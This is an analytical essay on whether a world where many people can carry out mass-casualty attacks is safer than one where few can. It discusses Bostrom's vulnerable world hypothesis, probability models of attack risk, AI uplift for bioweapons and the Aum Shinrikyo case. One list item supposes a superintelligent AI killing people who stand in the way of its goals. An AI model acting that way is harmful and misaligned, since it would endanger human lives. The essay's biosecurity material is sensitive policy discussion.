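# Is a World of Many Equally Powerful People Safer from Mass-Casualty Attack than a World Where a Few Hold Power?

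## The question, and what "power", "attack" and "safer" mean in it

Strategists have argued since the first atomic bombs about how many people should have the means of mass killing, and people who work on biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) argue about it now. Some think people are safest when everyone has about the same destructive power, because the others can deter, stop or outlast an attacker. Others think people are safest when very few have such power.

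Two imagined worlds, each with eight billion people and the same science, make the disagreement more exact. In the first, a million people can each carry out a mass-casualty attack, meaning an act intended to kill very many people, from thousands up to everyone. In the second, ten can. A *holder* is a person, group or government able to carry out such an attack on its own decision, so the first world has a million holders and the second has ten. The second is a case of *concentrated power*, in which only a few people, firms or governments are holders. The first is closer to *equal empowerment*, in which very many people have about the same capacity to harm and to defend, though still only one person in 8,000 is a holder.

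### Three claims

The case for the million-holder world is that an attacker there faces many people who can hit back. This may deter the attack, meaning that the attacker holds off because they expect punishment that outweighs the gain. The many can also build defences, and no single blow removes all of them. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, regards protection against concentrated power as a key to safe technological progress, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies*. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August 2026, makes a version of this argument for open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The signatories argue that if attackers use advanced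 AI, defenders need models of comparable ability, and that a small number of closed models would be "single points of failure". The argument carries over from computer security to mass killing only if would-be attackers care about punishment, someone can identify them, and ordinary people can afford defences.

The simplest answer is that a world with fewer holders of power is safer because it has fewer possible attackers. If the *per-holder risk*, the chance that one holder attacks in a given year, is the same in both worlds, a world with a million holders can expect 100,000 times as many attacks as a world with ten. The scientist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that nuclear weapons may stay unused as long as only a handful of countries have them, but that somebody would use them if thousands of rogue actors had them too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar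 argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). If only one in a million of those able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to, a handful of them is no great cause for alarm, but among very many, somebody will do it. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves the *apocalyptic residual*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued similarly about AI, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that small chances added up across millions of people make a major attack a serious risk.

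The counting argument works only if the chance that each holder attacks does not rise steeply as the number of holders falls. It might rise steeply, because the ten people at the top of a violent struggle for power are not a random sample of humanity. But they would have to be 100,000 times as likely to attack as the average member of the million for the expected number of attacks to be the same in both worlds.

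Another argument for concentrating power is that if many people hold it, someone will sooner or later obtain a *decisive weapon* and use it. Such a weapon lets whoever gets it first defeat or destroy everyone else before they can respond. Even a holder who would never kill for pleasure may strike because a rival is about to have the same weapon. Bostrom notes that nuclear strategists widely credit the stability of the later Cold War to *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack, which both superpowers had by the mid-1960s. He argues that if technology had made this impossible, mutual fear could easily have started an all-out war.

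That story involved only two parties, which makes it hard to use against equal empowerment. A race for a decisive weapon is dangerous with two holders as well as with ten, so the argument, read strictly, favours a single holder over ten. To justify concentrating power in a few hands, one must also show that a few holders can watch one another, keep their ability to retaliate and shut out newcomers, and that a million cannot.

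The counting argument and the race argument both favor concentrating power, but they rest on different assumptions, so either can fail while the other holds. The counting argument depends on a few people having very unusual motives, even if no weapon is decisive, while the race argument depends on a decisive weapon, even if everyone's motives are ordinary. Cutting the number of holders from a million to a thousand removes 99.9% of the danger under the counting argument, but may achieve little under the race argument, because a thousand holders can still race.

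People often conflate the two. The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* starts by arguing that deterrence breaks down as the number of actors grows, and that among enough actors some will be terrorists or irrational. *Offence-dominant* weapons are those that make attacking much cheaper or easier than defending. The post's remedy is early *non-proliferation*, which means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more holders. Somebody has to enforce this, and the post predicts that the American and Chinese governments will do so by reaching the most advanced AI first and using their lead to strip offensive capability from everyone else. That would give whoever gets there first a decisive advantage, which is exactly what people who make the race argument fear. The remedy works only if the winners can be trusted not to use that advantage to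 kill people.

### Weapons, defences and authority

"Power" in this debate means at least three things. *Destructive capacity* is the ability to carry out a mass-casualty attack. *Defensive capacity* is the ability to prevent such an attack, reduce its harm or survive it. *Political authority* is the recognised right to make decisions that bind other people, including decisions about weapons. Many people in a society can hold any one of these while only a few hold another.

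A democracy with nuclear weapons spreads political authority among millions of voters but leaves control of the weapons to a handful of officials. Switzerland has no nuclear weapons but has shelter places for roughly its whole population, so almost everyone there has some defence against weapons that only a few foreign governments hold. Biology may produce the opposite pattern, in which anyone could attack but only governments and large firms could mount a defence. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei worried that capable AI models could let people make biological weapons quickly from widely available materials, while defence would take an organised effort of several years even in the best case.

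Destructive capacity has spread among states but hardly at all among people, and North Korea shows how much this difference matters. The forum post uses the country as a reassuring example because the United States, despite its vastly stronger conventional forces, cannot impose its will on a government with nuclear weapons. A commenter drew the opposite lesson, because North Korea's citizens have no comparable threat to hold over their own rulers, who treat them accordingly.

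The commenter also argues that political authority comes from destructive capacity. When firearms let a peasant kill a knight, the powerful had to take the masses into account, and democracy followed from the masses' "threat-value". On this view, cheap offence-dominant weapons are a good thing. The historical claim may have some truth to it, but going from muskets to weapons of mass killing is a large step. Unlike a musket aimed at a knight, a plague also threatens the peasant's own village, which makes it a poor tool for bargaining, and one person can release it without the other peasants' agreement. The commenter's main fear is also subjugation rather than mass killing, although a government with nothing to fear from its people is free to commit either.

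The same distinction narrows the dispute over open-weight models. The letter's signatories are mostly talking about defensive capacity and dependence on a few suppliers. Amodei is talking about destructive capacity when he doubts that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. A single release can spread both kinds of capacity, and the question is then which spreads faster.

### Three meanings of "safer"

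"Safer" can mean that an attack of any size is less likely, that the expected number of deaths is lower, or that human extinction is less likely. These measures can rank the same two worlds differently, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose each world contains a million identical weapons, each of which kills 20,000 people. In the million-holder world, each holder has one weapon. In the ten-holder world, each has 100,000, enough to kill two billion people. In both worlds, each holder has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking in any year, and a holder who attacks uses all their weapons. Suppose also that an attack with 100,000 weapons has a one-in-a-hundred chance of leading, through famine and collapse, to the death of all eight billion people. This example leaves out deterrence and defence.

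| | A million holders, one weapon each | Ten holders, 100,000 weapons each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one attack in a year | about 63% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 20,000 | about 20,600 |
| Chance of extinction in a year | practically nil | about 1 in 10 million |

The chance that one holder refrains is 0.999999. Multiplying that by itself a million times gives about 0.37, the chance that all of them refrain, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one attacks. Expected deaths are the deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, then added up.

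The ten-holder world is clearly the better choice for someone who wants to avoid any attack, but someone who cares most about extinction should choose the million-holder world. Expected deaths are nearly equal, because both worlds have the same stock of weapons and each weapon has the same chance of use. With ten holders, the deaths come in one enormous disaster every 100,000 years or so instead of a smaller one in most years. The ten-holder world's extra 600 expected deaths a year come from the extinction cases. The totals diverge if the ten differ in character from the million. If each of the ten is twice as likely to attack as each of the million, their world can expect about 41,200 deaths a year; if half as likely, about 10,300.

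Bostrom defines the devastation of civilization as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. With eight billion people, 15% is 1.2 billion. One full-arsenal attack in the ten-holder world would kill more than that, while it would take 60,000 separate attacks to kill that many in the million-holder world.

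All of this assumes that harm grows with the number of weapons an attacker has, which is not true of some weapons. Bostrom imagines a biological agent that a semi-skilled team of five could produce in a year and that would kill billions in a single release. If every holder in the example had such an agent, dividing up the stock would not limit the harm one holder could do. The million-holder world would face a 63% chance each year of losing billions of people, and at equal per-holder risk it would do worse on all three measures. The choice of measure therefore matters most for weapons that kill in proportion to their number, like bombs, and much less for anything that spreads by itself.

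### Why the question is live

Bostrom counts nine states with nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no group outside government has ever had one. The main reason is that the material for a bomb is very hard to produce. Biotechnology and AI may not have such a bottleneck. Nielsen worries about *superintelligence*, AI that can outperform humans at virtually any cognitive task. He thinks the danger lies in the power it would give the people who use it, even if they never lose control of it.

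Open-weight models make the question more immediate, because no developer can recall a model once people have downloaded it. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. If that is right, a company that restricts access to its best model keeps that level of cyber capability in few hands for about half a year.

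The evidence for biology is more mixed. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. Access to AI models did not significantly improve the novices' ability to complete a set of laboratory tasks, though those with access got somewhat further through the intermediate steps. The models in the trial are well behind those of late 2026. On computer-based tasks, however, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, according to a study cited in the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one recent study in which AI systems without safeguards gave substantial help on tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies, many of them small and soon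 out of date, had found little or none. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that inexperience in the laboratory was never much of a safeguard.

Users with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, since they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). If AI does add to the number of holders, the early additions may well be people like these, and the holders would then grow from a few governments to some thousands of trained individuals well before they included everybody. AI developers and government AI institutes already treat a major AI-enabled terror attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A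 Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026).

Concentrated power is also dangerous, and Amodei ranks that danger above misuse by many people, which comes second. His primary fear in the July statement is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it to gain permanent military superiority. Anthropic had just declined to sign the open-weights letter, which followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. Amodei opposed a ban on such models and asked for safety testing of all sufficiently capable ones, open or closed.

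A month earlier, Asawa and Gonzalez described the two camps in similar terms in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026) and rejected the choice between them. They want publicly backed institutions where independent researchers can study the most capable models, advise governments and publish what is safe to share, without releasing the weights to everyone. In the vocabulary above, this would spread knowledge and some political authority, but not destructive capacity.

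## How the number of people able to attack changes the risk

Bostrom uses an alternative history of the atomic bomb to illustrate the danger of many people being able to cause mass destruction. After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

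In this "easy nukes" world, Szilard cannot keep the secret for long. He can persuade other physicists to stop publishing only by telling them why, which spreads the idea. If the government closes the physics departments, the students it throws out will wonder what the danger was, and some will work it out. Scientists abroad will discover the method on their own. Confiscating the ingredients is hopeless, because glass and metal are everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who just want to see what happens then destroy many cities, but governments hold on through constant surveillance and on-the-spot executions. In his pessimistic version, law and order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

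The story differs from the real 1933 only in how many people can carry out an attack. The people in it are no more violent than people were then.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom generalises the story into the *vulnerable world hypothesis*, that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has left its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is roughly the world as it is now. States cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone opposes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely enough to include an "apocalyptic residual" of people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

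The bar for devastation, 15% of humanity dead or world output more than halved for over a decade, is high. As a share of world population, a 15% death toll would be more than double that of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War combined. The Great Depression cut world output by 15% or less. Bostrom also defines a version of the hypothesis that sets the bar at extinction, but he mostly uses the lower one, because even people highly suspicious of surveillance might accept a lot of it to prevent something well short of extinction. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

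"Easy nukes" is an example of what Bostrom calls a *Type-1 vulnerability*, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual alone makes devastation extremely likely. The easier a technology is to use, the less destructive it has to be to qualify, and vice versa. A thermonuclear weapon that anyone could make at home in an afternoon would certainly qualify. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to make one bomb of a few kilotons, the technology might not qualify, because most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a biological agent that kills billions in that time, he thinks civilization would probably be gone within a few years.

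The bomb and the biological agent take equal effort to make, so about the same number of people could make each. They differ in how many successful attacks it would take to reach the bar. It would take 1,200 bombs that each kill a million people, but only one release of the agent. The bombers would not have to coordinate. Bostrom thinks it plausible that, if nuclear weapons were easy to make, hundreds of individuals would each destroy at least one city for their own reasons.

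### From one holder to many

The argument that more holders mean more danger has five premises:

1. A technology lets one holder carry out a mass-casualty attack without anyone else's help.
2. Each holder has some chance, *p*, of attacking in a given year, and *p* is no lower when there are many holders than when there are few.
3. Whether one holder attacks has no bearing on whether another does.
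4. Nobody stops the attack or contains the harm.
5. One successful attack is enough for disaster.

Given these, the method that gave the yearly chance of an attack in the million-holder world works for any number of holders, *N*:

chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

While *N* × *p* is small, the risk is close to *N* × *p*, so doubling the number of holders roughly doubles the risk. When *N* × *p* reaches 1, the risk is about 63%, and at 5 it is over 99%. For any *p* above zero, the risk approaches 100% as the number of holders grows. Bostrom points out that the same happens with well-meaning people who differ in judgement. If enough scientists are each free to publish a dangerous weapon design, one of them will probably decide that publishing it is a good idea, even if nearly all the others disagree.

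The risk of an accident also rises with the number of people who could cause one. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, imagines a planet of ten billion people on which 500 have access to a "doomsday button". Each of the 500 has a 1% chance of pressing it by accident in any decade. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so civilization has a 99% chance of collapsing within the decade. With ten such people, the chance would be just under 10%.

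Torres sees no apparent connection between good character and avoiding mistakes. If that is right, *p* is above zero even in a world where nobody wants to kill anyone, and handing out buttons is still dangerous. But the 1% figure is invented, and it is high for any button with a decent safety catch. If each person's chance of a mistake were one in 100,000 per decade, the risk from the same 500 people would be only 0.5%.

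Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilization can expect to last. In this model *E* is the number of people able to end civilization and *P* is the yearly chance that any one of them does. The chance that civilization is still there after *y* years is

C(*y*) = (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*)

The exponent multiplies people by years, because a thousand people holding the power for one year pose the same risk as one person holding it for a thousand. Setting C(*y*) to one half gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(*E* × *P*), where 0.7 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded. Sotos estimated *E* from counts of authors in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. Even with optimistic assumptions about human psychology, the model gives humanity a median survival time of decades to centuries. For a median of 100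 years with a million capable people, *P* would have to be about seven in a billion.

Sotos offers this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations in a universe that ought to have produced many. If half of the remaining civilizations die in each median survival time, only about one in 10^24 is left after 80 such periods. Cooper (2013) had argued similarly in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* that every species that reaches its space-faring age almost immediately uses its computers to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual eventually designs a pathogen that kills everyone.

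Both inputs to the Sotos model are poorly supported. Publishing a biomedical paper is a weak proxy for being able to start a plague, and some capable people publish nothing. Nobody has observed *P*, because as far as anyone knows no individual has ever had the power to end civilization. The formula also keeps *E* and *P* fixed forever, whereas Bostrom allows that a period of vulnerability could end once protection becomes affordable. If *E* × *P* is 1% a year and the danger lasts for 30 years, civilization has a 74% chance of surviving. The remaining 26% risk is frightening, but the chance of survival is far higher than one in 10^24.

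### How much more dangerous the few would have to be

In these formulas, the risk of an attack depends almost entirely on the number of holders multiplied by the risk per holder, so a small group is about as dangerous as a large one if each member is proportionally more likely to attack. If a million holders each have a 1 in 100 million chance of attacking in a year, the yearly chance of an attack is about 1%. It is also about 1% if ten holders each have a 1 in 1,000 chance. In either world, an attack becomes more likely than not after about 70 years.

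The break-even ratio therefore equals the ratio of the numbers of holders, here 100,000. If all eight billion people were holders, keeping the yearly risk at 1% would require a per-holder risk of about 1 in 800 billion.

Torres has a thought experiment that seems to show that character matters more than numbers, but the numbers in it differ only by a factor of about four. One world is populated by peaceniks, virtually all of whom have access to many kinds of world-destroying weapon. The other is populated by psychopaths, a quarter of whom have access to only one kind. Judged by access alone, the second world sounds safer. But it has about a quarter as many people with access, so it is worse if the psychopaths are more than about four times as dangerous as the peaceniks. It is much harder for character to outweigh a ratio of 100,000.

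The ratio may be smaller than it looks, because a world with ten nuclear governments can have many more than ten holders. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner, as saying that for much of the Cold War, officials several levels down the American chain of command had the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Still more officers lacked the authority but could physically launch them. During the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters at one point had all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. If 100 people in each of ten governments could start an attack on their own, the world would have 1,000 holders, and the break-even ratio against a world with a million holders would fall from 100,000 to 1,000.

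The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same as the number of holders grows. Fear of retaliation might change it, but so might differences between the new holders and the existing ones. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives an example of the second effect, using a model that estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model sorts people by education and estimates how many at each level could carry out such an attack, how many would try, and how often an attempt would cause an epidemic.

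Righetti estimates that 89,000 people are now able to attack. In a scenario where AI coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody adds new safeguards, the number rises to 981,000. The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the yearly risk of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. The yearly risk per capable person therefore falls from about 1 in 59 million to 1 in 93 million.

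It falls because most of the newcomers have less specialised training, and Righetti assumes that such people are less likely to try. The assumed current rates are 0.3 per million per year for people with laboratory doctorates in biology, 0.03 for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 0.01 for others. However, the AI scenario doubles the rates for the two less-trained groups, on the grounds that people are more willing to try something that is more likely to work. Without that doubling, the report's central figures give a risk of about 0.7% instead of 1.05%.

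These estimates rest more on judgement than measurement, and they are very uncertain. The 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% for present risk and 0.15% to about 13% for the AI scenario. Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and reached similar estimates, with a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The relative sizes are more useful for the counting argument than the absolute ones. The risk per holder fell by a bit more than a third while the number of holders grew elevenfold. It would have had to fall by about 91% to keep the total risk unchanged.

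Defence is easy to add to the formula. If the police or the health system stops nine attempts in ten, the risk of a successful attack falls to about a tenth. But a defence that works equally well in both worlds doesn't change the break-even ratio. To cancel the difference between ten holders and a million, the million-holder world would need defences that let through only one in 100,000 of the attacks that would succeed in the ten-holder world. People who favour equal empowerment therefore have to show that defence gets much better when many people have power, not just that it is possible.

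### One attack or many

Torres, Sotos and Cooper all assume that one successful attack is enough. That assumption fits a pathogen that spreads by itself, but with bombs the total harm must reach the threshold.

The number of people able to attack also changes how much it matters whether they act independently. Suppose a million holders carry out an average of one attack per century. If they act independently, the chance of at least one attack in a century is 63%. Now suppose the average stays the same, but attacks come only in bursts of ten, perhaps because a war or a violent movement sets off ten holders together. Bursts then happen only once per thousand years on average.

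| Chance of disaster within a century | Attacks are independent | Attacks come in bursts of ten |
|---|---|---|
| If one attack is enough | 63% | about 10% |
| If it takes ten attacks | about 1 in 9 million | about 10% |

If would-be attackers tend to act together, the same number of attacks is packed into fewer occasions. This lowers the danger from weapons that need to work only once, such as a plague, but makes the danger far greater from weapons that must work many times, such as bombs. In that case, the counting argument overstates the danger from a plague and understates the danger from bombs.

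The table holds the average number of attacks fixed, but copycats would probably raise it. Bostrom expects that the first attack with an easy nuke would lead more people to think of doing the same. A government frightened by the first attack might, however, crack down and prevent later ones. Neither effect matters if the first attack kills everyone.

Decisions to attack are even less likely to be independent when only a few hold power. Governments with nuclear weapons watch each other, and a strike by one is likely to provoke a strike by another. Retaliation doesn't change the chance that somebody strikes first, which the formula still gives, but it means that in a world with ten holders, one decision to attack could easily lead to the use of several arsenals.

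The benefit of reducing the number of attackers also depends on how many successful attacks it takes to devastate civilization. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the next such technology will be. It might take one attacker to devastate civilization, or a thousand, or a million. If each tenfold step in that range is equally likely, halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only when the number required lies between half the old total and the old total. That covers about 10% of the possibilities if the range has three tenfold steps, and 5% if it has six.

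By the same reasoning, very large reductions in the number of holders are more useful. Going from a million holders to ten, at the same per-holder risk, covers five tenfold steps, which is most of the range. Modest restrictions on who may own dangerous equipment would therefore improve safety much less than keeping the technology almost entirely out of private hands. The exception is when a technology is new and perhaps only specialists in one kind of laboratory can use it. Bostrom thinks that screening applicants to those laboratories more closely could make a meaningful difference for a few years.

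### Whether there will ever be many holders

Having many possible attackers increases the risk only if some technology puts mass killing within their reach. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is moving that way. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) notes that many people in the technology world believe small groups are becoming able to do more damage, through means such as guns, bombs, germs and computer hacking, but says that nobody has produced a data series showing such a trend for any of these. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person acting alone cannot kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg reported no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. He found that an index of weapon lethality rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but that the AK-47 and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal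 per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

This is a fair complaint about people who treat the trend as obvious, but it is weaker as a forecast. Past damage is weak evidence about a capability that people have recently gained and not yet used. If Righetti is roughly right that tens of thousands of people could now engineer a virus, Kelly's claim no longer holds for them. The comments also date from 2012 and 2018, before AI could help anyone in a laboratory.

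Another, more general reason for optimism is that physics and biology may contain no easy route to mass destruction. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls this sort of view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". In one formulation, humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its own destruction nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. Nielsen sees a range of positions between a friendly and a vulnerable world, and says he implicitly believed in the friendly one for most of his life but has begun to doubt it.

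Nielsen disputes the argument that the world must be friendly because easy destruction would have happened by now. He says natural processes have produced combinations more or less at random and covered only a tiny part of what is possible, whereas a person who understands the science can go straight to the dangerous part. A world can also be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it, and he gives the example of a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Fire would be practically unknown there, since carbon dioxide puts most fires out. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break carbon dioxide down and release oxygen, so the first person to learn enough chemistry to light the sand could burn everything in the fire's path.

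The example shows only that such a world is possible. It gives no reason to think we live in one, and Nielsen does not claim it does. Whether an easy method of mass killing exists may also change over time, because it depends partly on things people can change. For instance, how much harm a pathogen does depends on how well people's immune systems can respond to it.

### Not knowing the per-holder risk

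Nobody knows *p* to within a factor of a hundred, though the analysis so far has treated it as known. This uncertainty makes survival more likely than the simple formula suggests.

Suppose a million people are able to attack, and each has a probability *p* of 1 in 100 million of doing so in any given year. The chance of a century without an attack is then 37%. If *p* is instead equally likely to be zero or 2 in 100 million, its average is the same, but the chance of a century without an attack is 57%. This is the average of 100%, the chance if *p* is zero, and about 14%, the chance if *p* is 2 in 100 million. The result is higher than 37% because the chance rises more when *p* drops to zero (from 37% to 100%) than it falls when *p* doubles (from 37% to 14%).

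This works only for doubt about something all the holders share, such as how strong the ordinary human reluctance to kill strangers is. Known differences between holders do not help. If half of the million would never attack and the other half are each twice as likely to attack as the average, the chance of survival is very slightly lower, though it still rounds to 37%. The drop is easier to see with ten people. If each has a 10% chance of attacking, the chance that none of them attacks is 34.9%. If five have a 20% chance and five have none, it falls to 32.8%.

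"One person in a million would do it" could mean that each of a million people able to attack has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, which leaves a 37% chance that nobody attacks. At the extreme, it could instead mean that every million people include exactly one who certainly will attack, so the chance that nobody does is zero.

Uncertainty about a risk that is the same for every holder gives no special advantage to a world of many holders. Ten holders, each with an annual risk of either zero or 2 in 1,000, have the same 57% chance of a century without an attack. The uncertainty does mean that people can learn from surviving. After a century without an attack, the probability that the per-holder risk is zero has risen from 50% to 88%, and the expected risk for the following year has fallen from 1% to about 0.24%.

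The most dramatic result in Sotos, that one civilization in 10^24 survives, holds only if civilizations are alike in how dangerous their members are. If one civilization in a thousand had members who would never use such a weapon, at least one in a thousand would survive, and the model would be much less able to explain why we see no other civilizations.

Uncertainty about *p* is less reassuring for weapons that people can survive. If *p* is equally likely to be zero or 2 in 100 million, a million holders still produce an average of one attack per century, the same as if *p* were known to be 1 in 100 million. Because all the attacks happen in the case where *p* is higher, the uncertainty raises the chance of avoiding any attack at all, but it doesn't reduce expected deaths.

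## How many people would attack if they could

The counting argument depends on an estimate of how many people would commit mass murder if it were easy. At the extreme end of that group is what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, people whom threats do little to stop because they accept serious harm to themselves. He thinks that with a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every attacker.

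### The size of the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom thinks some people would commit mass destruction whatever the threatened punishment, mainly because people vary so much. For any action, however cruel or self-defeating, he expects a small fraction of people to choose it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and could not be deterred by any threat, which is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. This figure is a guess and isn't based on surveys or crime statistics.

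This guess is also a share of people, whereas the per-holder risk is a chance per year. If each of those 8,000 would attack once at some point in a 50-year adult life, the yearly risk is about 1 in 50 million per person. Righetti assumes 1 in 100 million per year for people without a science degree, so the two guesses for ordinary people differ only by a factor of two. Their closeness is mildly encouraging, but neither guess comes from observing people who had the means to attack.

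A rough figure is good enough for some purposes. Bostrom thinks halving the number of people who would attack would do little good, because he assumes that the number of people a new technology lets one person kill follows a log-uniform distribution, in which each tenfold step is equally likely. If a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks the actual number is about equally likely to be one million, ten million, 100 million, a billion or everyone alive.

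Suppose everyone in the residual carries out one successful attack, and 1.2 billion deaths count as the devastation of civilization. Then 8,000 attackers could devastate civilization with any of Bostrom's five technologies, 800 could do it with four of them, 80 with three, and eight with two. A single attacker could do it only with the technology that kills everyone. Each tenfold cut in the residual therefore removes about a fifth of the danger, and the last fifth remains until nobody is willing to attack. On these assumptions, it would matter little if Bostrom's guess were wrong by a factor of two, but a great deal if it were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

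### Wanting many people dead and wanting everyone dead

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, asks who would deliberately push a doomsday button if everyone on Earth had one. Anyone who understood the button's effect would have to be willing to die and also want everyone else to die. Most violent people don't meet both conditions. States and political terrorists generally want to survive, and a political goal such as the Irish Republican Army's aim of reclaiming Northern Ireland can't be achieved if humanity is extinct. Even suicide bombers usually die for a group that they hope will live on.

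Torres sorts the agents who might still destroy humanity or civilization into five types:

- **Superintelligent AI** might kill people out of malice, but more likely because they stood between it and its goals.
- **Idiosyncratic actors** have personal grudges or delusions. Torres thinks this may be the most numerous type.
- **Ecoterrorists** may want humanity gone for the sake of other species, or may only want to end industrial civilization. Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, wanted the latter.
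- **Religious terrorists** are most dangerous when they believe that the world must perish before God can save it.
- **Rogue states** are unlikely to seek extinction, but one that conquered the world could impose a permanent tyranny.

In another article, Torres adds negative utilitarians, who hold that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. Taken literally, some versions of this view imply that killing everyone would be right, because the dead do not suffer.

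Some religious groups have wanted to destroy the rest of the world, and others have killed themselves, as 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult did in 1997. As of 2016, Torres knew of no notable group that had aimed to do both.

This is reassuring about extinction but less so about mass-casualty attacks, because an attacker who wants to kill 10,000 people need not want to die or to end humanity. The two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 killed 13 people, but the propane bombs they placed in a cafeteria with 488 students failed to explode. Torres finds it plausible that they would have pushed a doomsday button. Nobody can check that, and people who hate their school don't necessarily want to kill everyone on Earth. But the two were clearly willing to kill hundreds of people and die themselves.

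A weapon that spreads can do more harm than the attacker intends. Someone who releases a pathogen to punish one city may start a pandemic. Torres makes a similar point about a state that uses nuclear missiles to force other governments to submit, but misjudges how many it can fire before it causes a nuclear winter.

What people say about mass killing is weak evidence of what they would do. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) quotes the Finnish activist Pentti Linkola, who said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation to press a button that killed millions. It also cites a 1989 article in *Earth First! Journal* that asked for research on a virus to eliminate humans and spare other species. People can easily say such things when they have no means of acting on them. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants humanity to die out, but it rejects violence and coercion.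 Anyone seriously planning an attack also has good reason to keep quiet, so public statements could make the number of people who would attack if they could look either larger or smaller than it is.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the record of attempts

A few groups have taken steps toward mass killing. RISE, a radical environmental group, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of revolutionaries. Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks it would probably have used them. The best-known case is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

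Aum began as a religious organisation. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the group had to set off the coming apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After Aum failed to win election to the Japanese parliament, it turned to violence and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and even a device for causing earthquakes. It hoped to start a world war, but even Aum did not want everyone dead, since it expected those with "great karma" and those under its protection to survive.

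On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. They killed 12 to 14 people, depending on the account, and injured many more. The death toll was far below the thousands that would make it a mass-casualty attack.

Aum fell so far short despite having many followers, plenty of money and its own scientists. One of them, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology at Kyoto University and tried to produce biological weapons. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that even Endo lacked the expertise and resources to succeed. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that groups that wanted to end humanity have generally had far more ambition than capability. Aum is therefore good evidence that the motive exists, and that in 1995 a group needed more than motive, money and a trained virologist to start a plague. It is much weaker evidence of how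 such a group would do with the tools of 2026.

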